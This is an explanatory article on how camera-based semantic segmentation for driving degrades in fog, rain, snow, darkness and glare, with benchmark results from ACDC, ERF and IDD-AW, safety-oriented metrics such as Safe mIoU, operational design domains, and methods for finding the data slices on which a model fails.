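# Driving Perception in Unusual Weather, and the Case for Caution in Deployment

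## How a car labels what it sees, and what weather does to it

Self-driving cars, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, use cameras to find the road and the people and vehicles on it. One widely studied way to turn camera images into something a computer can plan with is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Segmentation models learn from images that people have labelled by hand, and most of those images show clear weather in daylight. The models make more mistakes in fog, snow, heavy rain, darkness and glare.

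People often use this weakness to illustrate a wider problem in AI safety, which is what developers should do about a failure they know of before they release a system. For example, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* that segmentation models for driving "fail in unusual weather", so developers know to deploy such systems with caution and can design remedies that simulate varied weather.

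A team in this position a few months before launch has roughly five options. It can keep the car out of the weather in question. Volvo considered this for its Drive Me project in Gothenburg. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the engineer Dr Coelingh wanted to use data on light and visibility to decide whether the car should offer its self-driving mode at all. The team can also train the model on the missing weather, real or simulated. *Situation-Aware Model Refinement for Semantic Image Segmentation* describes one way to do this, in which researchers use a driving simulator to find the conditions that harm a model's performance most, collect new images of those conditions and retrain the model. The team can add sensors that are less affected by the weather than cameras are. It can equip the car to detect when conditions are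 too poor and stop. Or it can launch anyway, perhaps because it expects errors to be rare or expects a human driver to catch them.

These options can be combined. Which of them is enough depends on the kind of errors, how often the weather occurs and whether anyone is watching the road.

### From pixels to a driving decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, and perception software turns the recording into concepts the system can reason over. Planning software then predicts possible futures and picks a course of action, which low-level controllers carry out.

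Segmentation belongs to the second step. For each pixel, the model computes a score for every class on its list and keeps the class with the highest score. The result is a flat map of labels with the same shape as the photograph. To place a person 20 metres ahead and slightly to the left, the software has to combine this map with distances, for example from a second camera or a laser scanner. The planner then looks for a path that stays on the area labelled as road and clear of everything else. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, count road among the most important classes because path planning, driving decisions and localisation (working out where the car is) all depend on it.

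If the model labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, the planner gets no signal to brake unless another sensor contradicts the camera. If the model labels empty road as an obstacle, the car brakes needlessly. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, therefore argue that a model should also output a confidence score for each pixel's label, so that the planner can avoid the worst consequences of a doubtful label, such as a missed pedestrian.

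To measure how good the labels are, researchers mostly use intersection over union, or IoU. For a given class it is the number of pixels the model labelled correctly, divided by all pixels that belong to the class or that the model assigned to it:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + missed pixels + wrongly added pixels)

Suppose a pedestrian covers 400 pixels. The model finds 100 of them, misses 300, and labels 50 background pixels as part of the person. The IoU is 100/(100 + 300 + 50), or about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a planner, this may be equivalent to missing the pedestrian entirely. But a 1920 by 1080 image has more than two million pixels, so the 350 wrong ones are only about 0.02% of it, and the model's score would be 99.98% if measured by the share of pixels labeled correctly.

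Benchmarks usually report the mean of the IoU over all classes, the mIoU. This gives people the same weight as sky, which is an improvement on counting pixels, but the average can still hide a large drop in one class. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street images, has 19 classes. If the IoU for people fell from 0.80 to 0.22 and nothing else changed, the mIoU would fall by only three percentage points. Benchmarks also normally add up the pixels of a class over all test images before dividing, so one nearby pedestrian of 40,000 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant ones of 400 pixels each. The mIoU also takes no account of which wrong label a pixel receives, although mistaking a person for a rider is much less dangerous than mistaking a person for road. *IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a "Safe mIoU", which penalizes dangerous confusions.

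### How each kind of weather changes the image

Fog droplets scatter light, so part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and light scattered by the fog takes its place. Both effects grow with distance, so the kerb beside the car may look almost normal while a lorry further on fades into grey. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses the standard definition of visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast has dropped to 5% of its value in clear air. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so a pedestrian 50 metres ahead keeps roughly 40% of the clear-air contrast in the dataset's light fog (visibility of about 165 metres), 22% in moderate fog (100 metres) and 5% in dense fog (50 metres). *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway research, points out that lower contrast makes edges harder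 to recognise. Moisture can also condense on the lens and obscure the whole view.

Rain affects the image both in the air and on the glass. Falling drops scatter and refract light, which dims and distorts the background behind them. Drops on the lens can put parts of the image out of focus. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *ERF*, filmed rainstorms in Singapore from behind a windscreen and describe how these effects change as the rain gets stronger. In light rain, there is little more than a wet road and scattered drops. In heavy rain, the drops are large and dense, a fog-like veil covers distant buildings, and the wiper leaves a thin film of water that blurs the area it has just cleared. In the most violent rain, the drops merge into running water without clear edges, which bends the light by a different amount at each point.

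In one of their frames, running water blurred a car beyond recognition, and three of the strongest models they tested labelled it as fence, as road and as wall. A planner would still try to avoid a fence or a wall, but it treats road as somewhere to drive.

Falling snow hides parts of the background and makes the brightness flicker from frame to frame. Snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs and turns a grey surface white. Snow can also build up on the lens until it temporarily blocks the camera's whole view. Volunteers who used the testing tool of Gao and colleagues found that a commercial object detector from Google missed stop signs and bicycles when snow hid part of them.

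Glare is a problem because a camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image. When a low sun is in the frame, the area around it turns solid white, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the shaded side of the street turns black. Something similar happens briefly at the mouth of a tunnel. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a robustness test of driving models, imitates these conditions by multiplying the brightness of the whole image by 0.4 or 1.6. This is a rough approximation, since real glare usually spoils one region and leaves the rest usable. Strong shadows also cause trouble because their edges can look like the edges of the road.

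At night the camera receives less light. It can amplify the signal, which adds grain, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. Headlights illuminate a small part of the scene, and outside it colour and texture largely disappear. The remaining detail may be enough to find an object but not to identify it. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a night scene in which a detector drew a box closely around a train but labelled it a bus.

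The reason to add other sensors is that they have different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) compares the three main types, which are cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works as well at night as by day, but fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, so it has a shorter range and returns fewer points. It may also register falling snow as an obstacle and cause the car to brake, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. Radar, which uses radio waves, copes much better with fog, rain and snow. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged at every fog density, on the grounds that artificial radar fog would not reproduce any real failure. However, radar picks up false echoes in highly reflective surroundings, and cameras still provide the most information for identifying objects. A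 car that loses its cameras in fog may therefore still detect something ahead but have much less information for deciding whether it is a person.

### Why a model trained on clear days misreads them

A segmentation model learns to label roads from examples, not from a definition. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match those that people drew, and the model can come to depend on any regularity in the images that helps. In daytime photographs, for example, roads tend to be grey and the sky tends to be bright, but roads are no longer grey when snow covers them, and the sky is dark at night.

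A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues use a day-trained model running at night as an example of one form, the covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. A road at night is still a road, but few or none of the model's training images showed one at night. More fog or rain than the designers expected can cause the same kind of shift, and so can a camera fault.

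The training data make this shift almost unavoidable. Cityscapes provides 5,000 annotated images from 50 cities, all taken by day and in good conditions. In BDD100K, a larger driving collection, about 40% of the images for object detection are night scenes, but Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 345 night images, or 3%, in the part with pixel-level labels. One reason is the time that labeling takes. For the group's own dataset of 4,006 images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, annotators needed an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total. Parts of the images were unreadable even to people, so the annotators also needed the surrounding video and a second photograph of the same place in clear weather.

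Bad weather is difficult partly because it is unfamiliar to the model, which more training examples should reduce, and partly because it keeps information from reaching the camera. A patch of dense fog may hide a road, a car or nothing at all, and even a model trained on a million foggy images can at best make a better guess from the surroundings.

Some conditions other than weather also depart from the training data. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) took a model trained on Cityscapes and looked for descriptions of the images on which it did worse than its own average. Night, dusk, tunnels, motion blur and reflections on the road were among these descriptions in all three test collections. Fog and rain were among them in two, but not in the collection made up entirely of adverse conditions, where the model's average was presumably already low.

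### Common bad weather and rare extremes

"Unusual weather" covers conditions that vary widely in how often they occur. Darkness comes every day, and in many places rain and low sun are routine. They are unusual only relative to the training data. A weakness at dusk affects ordinary driving, whereas a weakness in once-a-decade rainfall affects a few hours in which a team could perhaps keep its cars parked.

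Yang and colleagues report that the World Meteorological Organization classes rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour as light, up to 7.6 mm as moderate, up to 50 mm as heavy and anything above that as violent. Violent rain is hard to capture on video. The team drove out to storms in Singapore for six months and recorded more than 30 videos, but only four met the threshold, at 56.8 to 76.0 mm per hour. Rain can be far heavier than this, and one storm in Zhengzhou, China, dropped more than 200 mm within an hour. What counts as extreme also depends on the place. Close to three billion people live in tropical regions where violent rain is common, so a car that is adequate for one city may be unfit for another.

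The vocabulary for fog is looser. *FogDrive* calls fog with a visibility of 100 metres "moderate", while *Lost in Fog* calls it "dense". A claim that a system "works in dense fog" therefore means little unless it includes a visibility distance.

### Where a car may drive, and who is watching the road

Engineers deal with such differences by defining an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, speeds, times and weather in which a driving system is designed and approved to operate. Claims about the system's safety hold only inside its ODD. An ODD might allow driving on city streets by day and night in rain up to a stated intensity, but exclude snow.

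A condition can fall inside the ODD without the model having learned to handle it. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may go unrecognised because only a few training images contained one. The same problem occurs with weather. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) found that pedestrian detection in simulations got worse once the fog setting reached 50%, a level it considers plausible for real use. It attributes the failures partly to training data that did not match the fog, and partly to an ODD that did not specify how much visibility the system needed.

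A car also has to notice when it leaves its domain. In degradation detection, a system checks whether its sensors or perception have become too poor to rely on. ROADVIEW, a European research project that ended in 2026, combined visibility detection with weather-dependent speed control, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026). Slowing down is a partial response, and *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) argues that the system should halt or hand over to a person once the incoming data differ from the training data by more than a measured threshold.

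When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a safe stopped state called the minimal risk condition, for example at the side of the road. Getting there also takes some perception, and a car that stops in a live traffic lane in fog creates a new hazard. The check therefore has to trigger while the car can still see well enough to find a place to stop.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A developer who knows that its model is weak in fog would have to show in the safety case why the car is acceptably safe despite that weakness.

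How much each element matters depends on who is driving. With driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has this task, so the system must cope with bad weather or stop by itself. The usual scale of automation runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). Driver assistance corresponds to levels 1 and 2, and today's robotaxis to level 4, which means driverless within a limited operational design domain (ODD).

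Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) observe in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that as automation improves, a driver with nothing to do finds it harder to stay attentive, which makes the driver a weaker safeguard. Their system was designed to predict failures two seconds ahead and alert the driver, but that leaves little time to look up, understand the situation and act.

### What outsiders know about the software in today's cars

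Most published measurements are of research models that anyone can download and test. Car makers and robotaxi companies disclose little about the perception software they currently use, and it may not contain a separate segmentation model. Hecker and colleagues distinguished two designs in 2018. In one, the software first recognises lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians, then plans around them. In the other, a single network learns to set steering and speed directly from camera images. Many systems have since moved towards the second design. The models in *Lost in Fog*, for example, are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce driving actions along with reasoning in words. Such a network can still fail in fog because its images lose the same contrast, but there may be no map of labels to show that it missed a pedestrian.

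Weather also affects how a car should drive, so a car with perfect labels could still go too fast for the conditions. *Inclement weather*, a blog post by Cruise, then a robotaxi company, describes how human drivers slow down and leave a larger gap when visibility is poor, and brake more gently when the road is wet.

For these reasons, incidents on public roads involving Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis are evidence about perception and decisions in general, but they do not prove that a segmentation network failed. A collision in fog may begin with a mislabelled image, a speed too high for the visibility or a warning that reached the driver too late, and an outsider often cannot tell which without the company's data.

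## Segmentation models tested in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Outsiders can test published segmentation models on photographs of real bad weather, though they cannot test the software inside a robotaxi. Scoring a model requires a correct label for every pixel, and bad-weather photographs with such labels were scarce until 2021. Sakaridis and colleagues searched BDD100K and found 1,346 labelled images of fog, night, rain or snow, but they considered the labels unreliable. Six smaller collections had between 40 and 326 images each.

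### The ACDC dataset

The group responded with ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. The researchers drove around Switzerland for several days with an ordinary action camera, mostly in urban areas but also on motorways and country roads. Each recording contains only one difficult condition, so the fog images, for example, come from dry weather in daylight. The researchers kept the stretches where the condition was intense and looked for complex and varied scenes. They ended up with 1,000 images each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night.

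They also drove each route in clear weather by day, and used GPS to pair every bad-weather image with a photograph of the same place. In a first pass, annotators labelled the bad-weather image without looking at any other, and left a pixel blank if they were unsure of its class. In a second pass, they consulted the clear photograph and the surrounding video, filled in some of the blanks and corrected mistakes. The two passes are part of the reason each image took 3.3 hours to annotate.

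About 85% of the pixels kept their label from the first pass, and the second pass added labels for roughly half of the rest. So about one pixel in thirteen has a label that people could not reliably have given from the image alone. The benchmark counts these pixels too, which means that even a model that reads images as well as a careful person would probably fall short of a perfect score. (A separate ACDC task rewards models for reporting low confidence in such places.)

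ACDC uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, so a model trained on one dataset can be tested on the other. Both datasets come from central Europe, so unfamiliar streets are less likely to explain a drop in score. ACDC has 1,600 training images, 406 validation images and 2,000 test images. The test images show different places from the training images, and the researchers keep the test labels secret.

### Models trained on clear days

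The table gives the mIoU in percent for two networks, each trained once on Cityscapes and once on ACDC. DeepLabv2 is the older design, and HRNet was among the best on Cityscapes at the time. The last column is calculated from the pooled pixels of all four conditions, so it is not the average of the four columns before it.

| Network | Training labels | Clear weather (Cityscapes) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
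|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 65.1 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | – | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 80.4 | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC | – | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

DeepLabv2 scored 27 points lower in bad weather than in clear weather. Its IoU on ACDC was 71.9 for road, 43.1 for person and 26.2 for sidewalk. Training on ACDC's labels raised the IoU for sidewalk to 62.3, but for person only to 51.1.

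HRNet scored 15 points higher than DeepLabv2 in clear weather but slightly lower in bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had enough capacity to fit the peculiarities of Cityscapes too closely. To test this, they trained it on both datasets together, and it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC. The same network could therefore handle both kinds of image once it was trained on both. A high score in clear weather thus gives developers poor evidence of how a network will perform in fog or darkness.

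The drop from 65.1 to 38.0 reflects differences in scenes and cameras as well as weather, and the ACDC team deliberately chose difficult images. Using the clear photographs of the same places would give a cleaner comparison, but the annotators labelled only the bad-weather images.

Another experiment raises the same doubt about the gains from training. DeepLabv3+, a successor of DeepLabv2, scored 45.7 in fog after training on Cityscapes and 68.7 after training on ACDC's fog images. It scored 65.2 after training only on ACDC's rain images. Perhaps fog and rain affect a network in similar ways, but some of the gain may also come from the camera and country that all ACDC images share.

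Adding more labels also brings diminishing returns. DeepLabv2 reached 47.1 with 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. The first 100 images, which took about 330 hours to annotate, brought more than half of the total gain.

### The hardest condition for pedestrians

All five Cityscapes-trained networks that the group tested had their lowest mean IoU (mIoU) at night. This was partly due to the sky, for which three of the five had a nighttime IoU of 0.1%, presumably because the skies in their training images were bright. Misclassifying the sky is a fairly harmless error for a car, but mIoU gives sky the same weight as people.

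People were hardest to segment in fog. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, the IoU for the person class was 53.5 in fog, 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. They attribute the low score in fog to low contrast combined with the small size of distant people in the image.

The Cityscapes-trained version of DeepLabv3+ is a more extreme case. Fog was its second-best condition, with an mIoU of 45.7 and an IoU of 82.3 for road, but its IoU for person was only 9.6. The model may have missed people, labeled other things as people, or both, and the published IoU does not separate these errors. A planner could not have relied on its person labels in fog, even though the average score made fog look like one of the model's better conditions.

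### Scores in 2026

Scores can improve because of more suitable labels, a better model design, or pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns general visual features from a very large collection of images before it is trained on labelled street images.

Models trained on ACDC's labels have improved little in accuracy since 2021. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists 78.4 as the best result for these models, from a network with more than 320 million parameters, compared with 75.0 for HRNet. Mask2Former, another large network in the comparison, scores 83.5 on clear Cityscapes images and 77.3 on ACDC. This gap of about six points is similar to HRNet's in 2021 after training on ACDC.

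The group's own model scores 75.07, level with HRNet, but has 39.5 million parameters instead of 65.9 million and uses less than half the computation. On a small computer built for robots and vehicles, it processes more than 90 images per second at reduced resolution. It scores 74.0 in fog, 78.6 in rain, 77.2 in snow and 64.6 at night. The night score is no better than HRNet's from five years earlier. Leta and colleagues explain that their design assumes the weather changes all channels of an image in a similar way. They measured a correlation above 0.8 between the channels for fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 for night, when sensor noise and artificial lights alter the image unevenly.

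Design and training method still matter a lot for small networks. In one of the group's comparisons, a network with 3.4 million parameters scored 56.0 on ACDC's validation images. Adding a branch designed to extract features unaffected by weather raised the score to 67.0. The score rose to 73.6 when the branch was first trained to reconstruct clear images from artificially fogged ones.

Models trained without ACDC's labels have improved far more. In 2021 the best of the five Cityscapes-trained networks scored 43.7. A community ranking, *Domain Adaptation on Cityscapes to ACDC*, now lists 77.6 for Rein (December 2023) and 78.8 for SoRA (December 2024). SoRA's score is slightly above the best result that Leta and colleagues list for models trained with ACDC's labels. The ranking relies on an archive and voluntary submissions, so it may lack newer, higher scores.

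Both methods take a large pre-trained model and adjust it slightly for street scenes, so this gain most likely comes from pre-training. Pre-training now seems to provide most of the improvement that bad-weather labels provided in 2021.

Pre-trained models can still be improved. In *Causal-Tune*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gained 4.8 points in snow over their baseline by filtering out the parts of a pre-trained model's features that they considered irrelevant to the labels. Unlabelled images of bad weather also help. In *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge*, Chai, Yan and colleagues (2026) built on DINOv2, a widely used pre-trained model, and scored 69 after training on clear images only and 79 after adding unlabelled images of bad weather. Their ten classes include trees, roads and buildings but no people or cars, so it is unclear how much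 of the gain would carry over to pedestrians.

### Violent rain and changing weather

A score of 78.8 on ACDC applies only to the weather in the Swiss recordings. The dataset excludes rain at night and fog with snowfall by design. Its rain is also milder than some cities get. Yang and colleagues class it as light in one place and heavy in another, but in neither as violent.

Their Singapore dataset, ERF, fills that gap with 100 labelled frames from the four storms with rainfall above 50 mm per hour. The annotators used neighbouring video frames to identify objects obscured by water, and at least two people checked every image. ERF has 18 classes, with none for trains because the team encountered no trains on the road.

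Yang and colleagues tested eleven image-based methods on these frames, and Rein scored highest, with an mIoU of 62.4. Its IoU was 93.3 for road and 89.9 for car, but only 48.1 for person, 25.3 for bicycle and 18.0 for rider. Rein's mIoU on ACDC is 77.6. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the classes, streets and camera differ, but the lower ERF score suggests that a high score on ACDC is not enough to show that a model can handle rain.

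The experiment also supports the pre-training explanation. Four of the tests used the same decoder (the part of the network that produces the labels) and the same Cityscapes training, but each used a different pre-trained model. Three of these models scored between 52.0 and 54.4, while DINOv2 scored 59.8. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 scored higher because it is larger and was pre-trained on a larger collection.

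Three methods that used video scored much worse, at 26.8 to 36.5, although a sequence of frames should make it easier to see past moving water. They used smaller, older networks and a different source dataset, so their low scores are only weak evidence against using video.

A hundred frames from four storms is a small sample. The figure for riders may depend on a few motorcyclists, and adding frames from a fifth storm could change it considerably.

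*CaRS*, a paper on segmentation in transitional weather, points out that most research treats weather conditions as separate and fixed, whereas a real drive may go from sun into rain within minutes. The light then changes abruptly, and for a while the scene matches neither the sunny nor the rainy training images.

The paper's dataset contains 46,880 ten-frame sequences covering 16 such transitions, including cloudy to rainy and foggy to sunny. A generative model produced the sequences by gradually blending two versions of the same street scene, such as a cloudy and a rainy one, so none of them shows real changing weather. Many of the source images already had artificial rain, fog or snow. The background stays still throughout each sequence, and the semantic segmentation labels distinguish only road from everything else.

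The *CaRS* model handles all 16 transitions in this dataset well, but the results outside it are weak. After training on the cloudy-to-rainy sequences alone, it scored an mIoU between 37 and 60 on the other transitions. A model trained on the whole dataset reached 44 on real images from BDD100K. By comparison, DeepLabv2, trained only on clear days, had an IoU of 71.9 for road on ACDC, although the images were different. *CaRS* identifies a real gap in testing, but how models behave while actual weather changes remains largely unmeasured.

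### Crowded roads

ACDC's images show orderly Swiss traffic, and most contain few road users. Shaik and colleagues recorded their dataset, IDD-AW, in Indian cities, villages and hills, where pedestrians, animals, rickshaws and motorcycles share the road less predictably. It has 5,000 labelled images, with 1,500 each for rain and fog and 1,000 each for snow and low light. More than 300 show over 20 road users.

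The researchers trained one network, InternImage, separately on four datasets. The version trained on Cityscapes scored 83 on Cityscapes but 46 on IDD-AW, and the version trained on ACDC scored 75 on ACDC but 48 on IDD-AW. A version trained on Indian streets in clear weather scored 54 on IDD-AW, and one trained on IDD-AW itself scored 64.

Training on Indian traffic thus helped more overall than training on bad weather, although IDD-AW also has a larger set of labels, which puts the European versions at a disadvantage. The exception was snow, where the version trained on clear Indian streets scored only 33 and the ACDC version 38. A company that moves a car from Zurich to Hyderabad could not assume that it would perform as well in the rain there.

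### A score that penalises dangerous confusions

IDD-AW also introduced "Safe mIoU". Shaik and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong label using a four-level tree of their 30 classes, in which similar classes share a branch. The distance between two classes is half the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. Truck and bus are at distance 1, while sidewalk and motorcycle are at distance 3.

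For an important class such as person, the safe IoU starts from the ordinary IoU and subtracts a penalty for each wrong label:

safe IoU = IoU − sum over wrong labels of (distance / 4) × (person pixels with that label / union)

The union is the denominator of the ordinary IoU. By default, every class except the sky and distant background counts as important. For an unimportant class, the penalty applies only where the model mistakes it for an important one. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

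In the earlier example of a pedestrian covering 400 pixels, the model finds 100, misses 300, and wrongly labels 50 background pixels as pedestrian. The union is 450 pixels and the ordinary IoU is 0.22, however the model labelled the 300 missed pixels. If it labelled them as rider, at distance 1, the penalty is 1/4 × 300/450, or 0.17, and the safe IoU is 0.06. (The paper gives this distance as 1 in one place and 2 in another.) If it labelled them as a class at distance 3, the penalty is 0.50 and the safe IoU is −0.28.

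The model trained on IDD-AW had an mIoU of 64 on the IDD-AW test images, but a Safe mIoU of 51. Its results in rain show that a model can have a respectable average and still miss pedestrians. Its mIoU in rain was 62 and its IoU for road was 96, but for person its IoU was 48 and its safe IoU was 15.

These two numbers also indicate what kind of mistake the model made. Since 48% of the union was correct, missed pixels can make up at most 52% of it. For the penalty to reach 33 points, the classes predicted for those pixels must have been an average distance of at least 2.5 from the true class. The model therefore labelled much of the pedestrians' area as something quite different, such as part of the street or a vehicle, rather than mainly confusing pedestrians with riders.

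Safe mIoU is a better guide to danger than mIoU, but its tree groups classes by what they are, while the risk depends on how the planner responds to them. A pedestrian labelled as road is in more danger than one labelled as a wall, and the tree was not designed to capture this difference. The tree distance between two classes is also the same in both directions, so labelling road as a person, which causes needless braking, has the same distance as labelling a person as road.

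Distant pedestrians also have little effect on either score because they occupy few pixels. Both scores evaluate each image separately, whereas a car receives many images per second and may detect a person in one frame after missing them in the previous one. None of these benchmarks counts how many pedestrians a model misses for so long that the car can no longer stop in time.

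## Finding the conditions in which a model fails

ACDC sorts its images into fog, night, rain and snow, so a model's accuracy can be measured in each condition. A developer's own test drives usually produce thousands of unsorted images and a list of those the model got wrong. To act on that list, an engineer needs a description of when the model fails, such as "the model misses pedestrians at dusk on wet roads". The company can then collect more images in those conditions or keep its cars from driving in them.

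A slice is a subset of the data that people can describe in words and on which the model does worse than average. The description matters as much as the errors, because the set of all images the model got wrong has an error rate of 100%, but an engineer learns nothing new from it.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, describe a two-stage process in which developers use a few errors to form a hypothesis about when the model fails, then check it on more examples of those conditions. Three missed pedestrians at dusk may be a pattern or a coincidence, and developers need the error rate over many dusk images to tell which. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a detector that seems to miss stop signs in snow. The company could gather images in snowy regions or delay the launch there, but that effort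 would be wasted if the hypothesis is wrong.

### Searching a fixed list of tags

If every image had tags such as "dusk" and "wet road", finding slices would mostly mean counting. Few driving datasets have detailed tags, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generate them automatically in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*.

Their method starts from a list of attributes that safety experts consider relevant, for example because the ODD mentions them. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then picks the best-fitting attributes for each image. To study missed pedestrians, the group cut each pedestrian out of the image and had CLIP tag the cut-outs by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. The existing annotations provided size and, in one dataset, occlusion (whether something hides part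 of the person).

Next, a search algorithm called SliceLine looks for tags and pairs of tags with high error rates. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed it for data tables, and made an exact search feasible for large ones by skipping combinations that cannot score well. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single tags and 144 pairs, or 162 possible slices. With the default settings, the score of a slice is:

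score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (all samples − slice samples) / slice samples

The second term penalises small slices. A slice with twice the average error rate scores 0.5 if it contains 10% of the data, but −4.0 if it contains 1%. The search ignores slices with less than 1% of the data, which excludes flukes but also rare weather.

The last step corrects for wrong tags. If CLIP tags some clear images as foggy, they dilute the slice and make the model look better in fog than it is. The researchers checked 60 cut-outs per tag by hand to estimate its precision, meaning how often the tag is right. They then estimated the true error rate as follows:

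true error = (E₁ × P₀ − E₀ × (1 − P₁)) / (P₁ + P₀ − 1)

E₁ and E₀ are the error rates on images with and without the tag. P₁ is the precision of the tag, and P₀ is the share of untagged images that lack the attribute. Suppose a model misses 31% of the pedestrians tagged as in fog and 11.5% of the others, with P₁ = 0.70 and P₀ = 0.95. The formula gives a true miss rate of 40% in fog.

If a tag is barely better than a guess, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the method discards the slice. The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found is not always true. This assumption seems especially doubtful for weather, since dense fog makes an image hard for both models.

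The group tried the method on 202,599 celebrity portraits for which the correct tags are known. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of them, and the worst slices all involved hats. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from the raw tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with a hat and no beard, the corrected estimate was 69%, but the true rate was 51%. The researchers consider overestimates acceptable for safety, although a developer who relied on one might restrict a car needlessly.

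### Weak slices in three published models

The group then tested a pedestrian detector and two segmentation models. The table shows the worst slice for each. The averages are calculated from the published gaps.

| Model and dataset | Average error | Worst slice | Pedestrians in slice | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | not blurry, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
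| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railway scenes) | 64.4% | young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

Some of these large differences rest on unreliable tags. All five of the worst BDD100K slices include the tag "not blurry", and only 48% of the cut-outs with that tag were actually sharp. The opposite tag was right 71% of the time, so correcting for wrong tags means dividing any observed difference by 0.19, which multiplies it by about five. Each precision is uncertain by about 0.06, and if both were off by that much in the same direction, the factor would be about 3 or about 14. The finding that the detector performs poorly on partly hidden pedestrians is more believable, because that tag came from the dataset's own annotations.

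The railway figure has a similar problem. The published gap of 46 points would put the error rate at 110%, so the rate was apparently capped at 100%.

On Cityscapes, all five of the worst slices involve dark skin. But the dark-skin tag was right only 55% of the time, and Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, so these slices may partly reflect dim lighting. If the model does perform worse on people with dark skin, that would be a serious fault, and more training images of them might reduce it.

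None of the tags describes the weather, though the method would allow weather tags. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), a system for searching driving recordings, has a suitable vocabulary, which separates heavy rain from mist and includes lens flare and droplets on the lens. A team looking for weather slices would also have to reconsider which pedestrians to exclude. The 2025 experiments excluded small ones because they are hard to tag and would dominate the results, but distant pedestrians appear small, and fog hides them first.

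### Grouping errors before naming them

A fixed list cannot reveal a weakness that nobody thought to include. An older approach groups the errors first and describes them afterwards. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each image into a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then clusters images that are alike in both content and type of error, and picks a phrase that matches each cluster. In 1,235 test cases with a known slice of data on which the model did poorly, it found the slice in 36%, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35%.

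Domino's descriptions can be too vague to use. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran it on the celebrity portraits, its top slice contained 64% of all the failures, and one of the suggested descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". An engineer would not know from that description what data to collect.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also clusters errors, but for a kind of model that first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from them. Researchers can change one concept at a time and see whether the answer changes, which links the explanation to the model's own calculation. In a standard test with land and water birds, on average 83% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching clusters belonged to the known weak slices, compared with 62% for Domino.

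In one of their clusters, the model misclassified land birds in front of lakes as water birds. It had also misclassified these birds as medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

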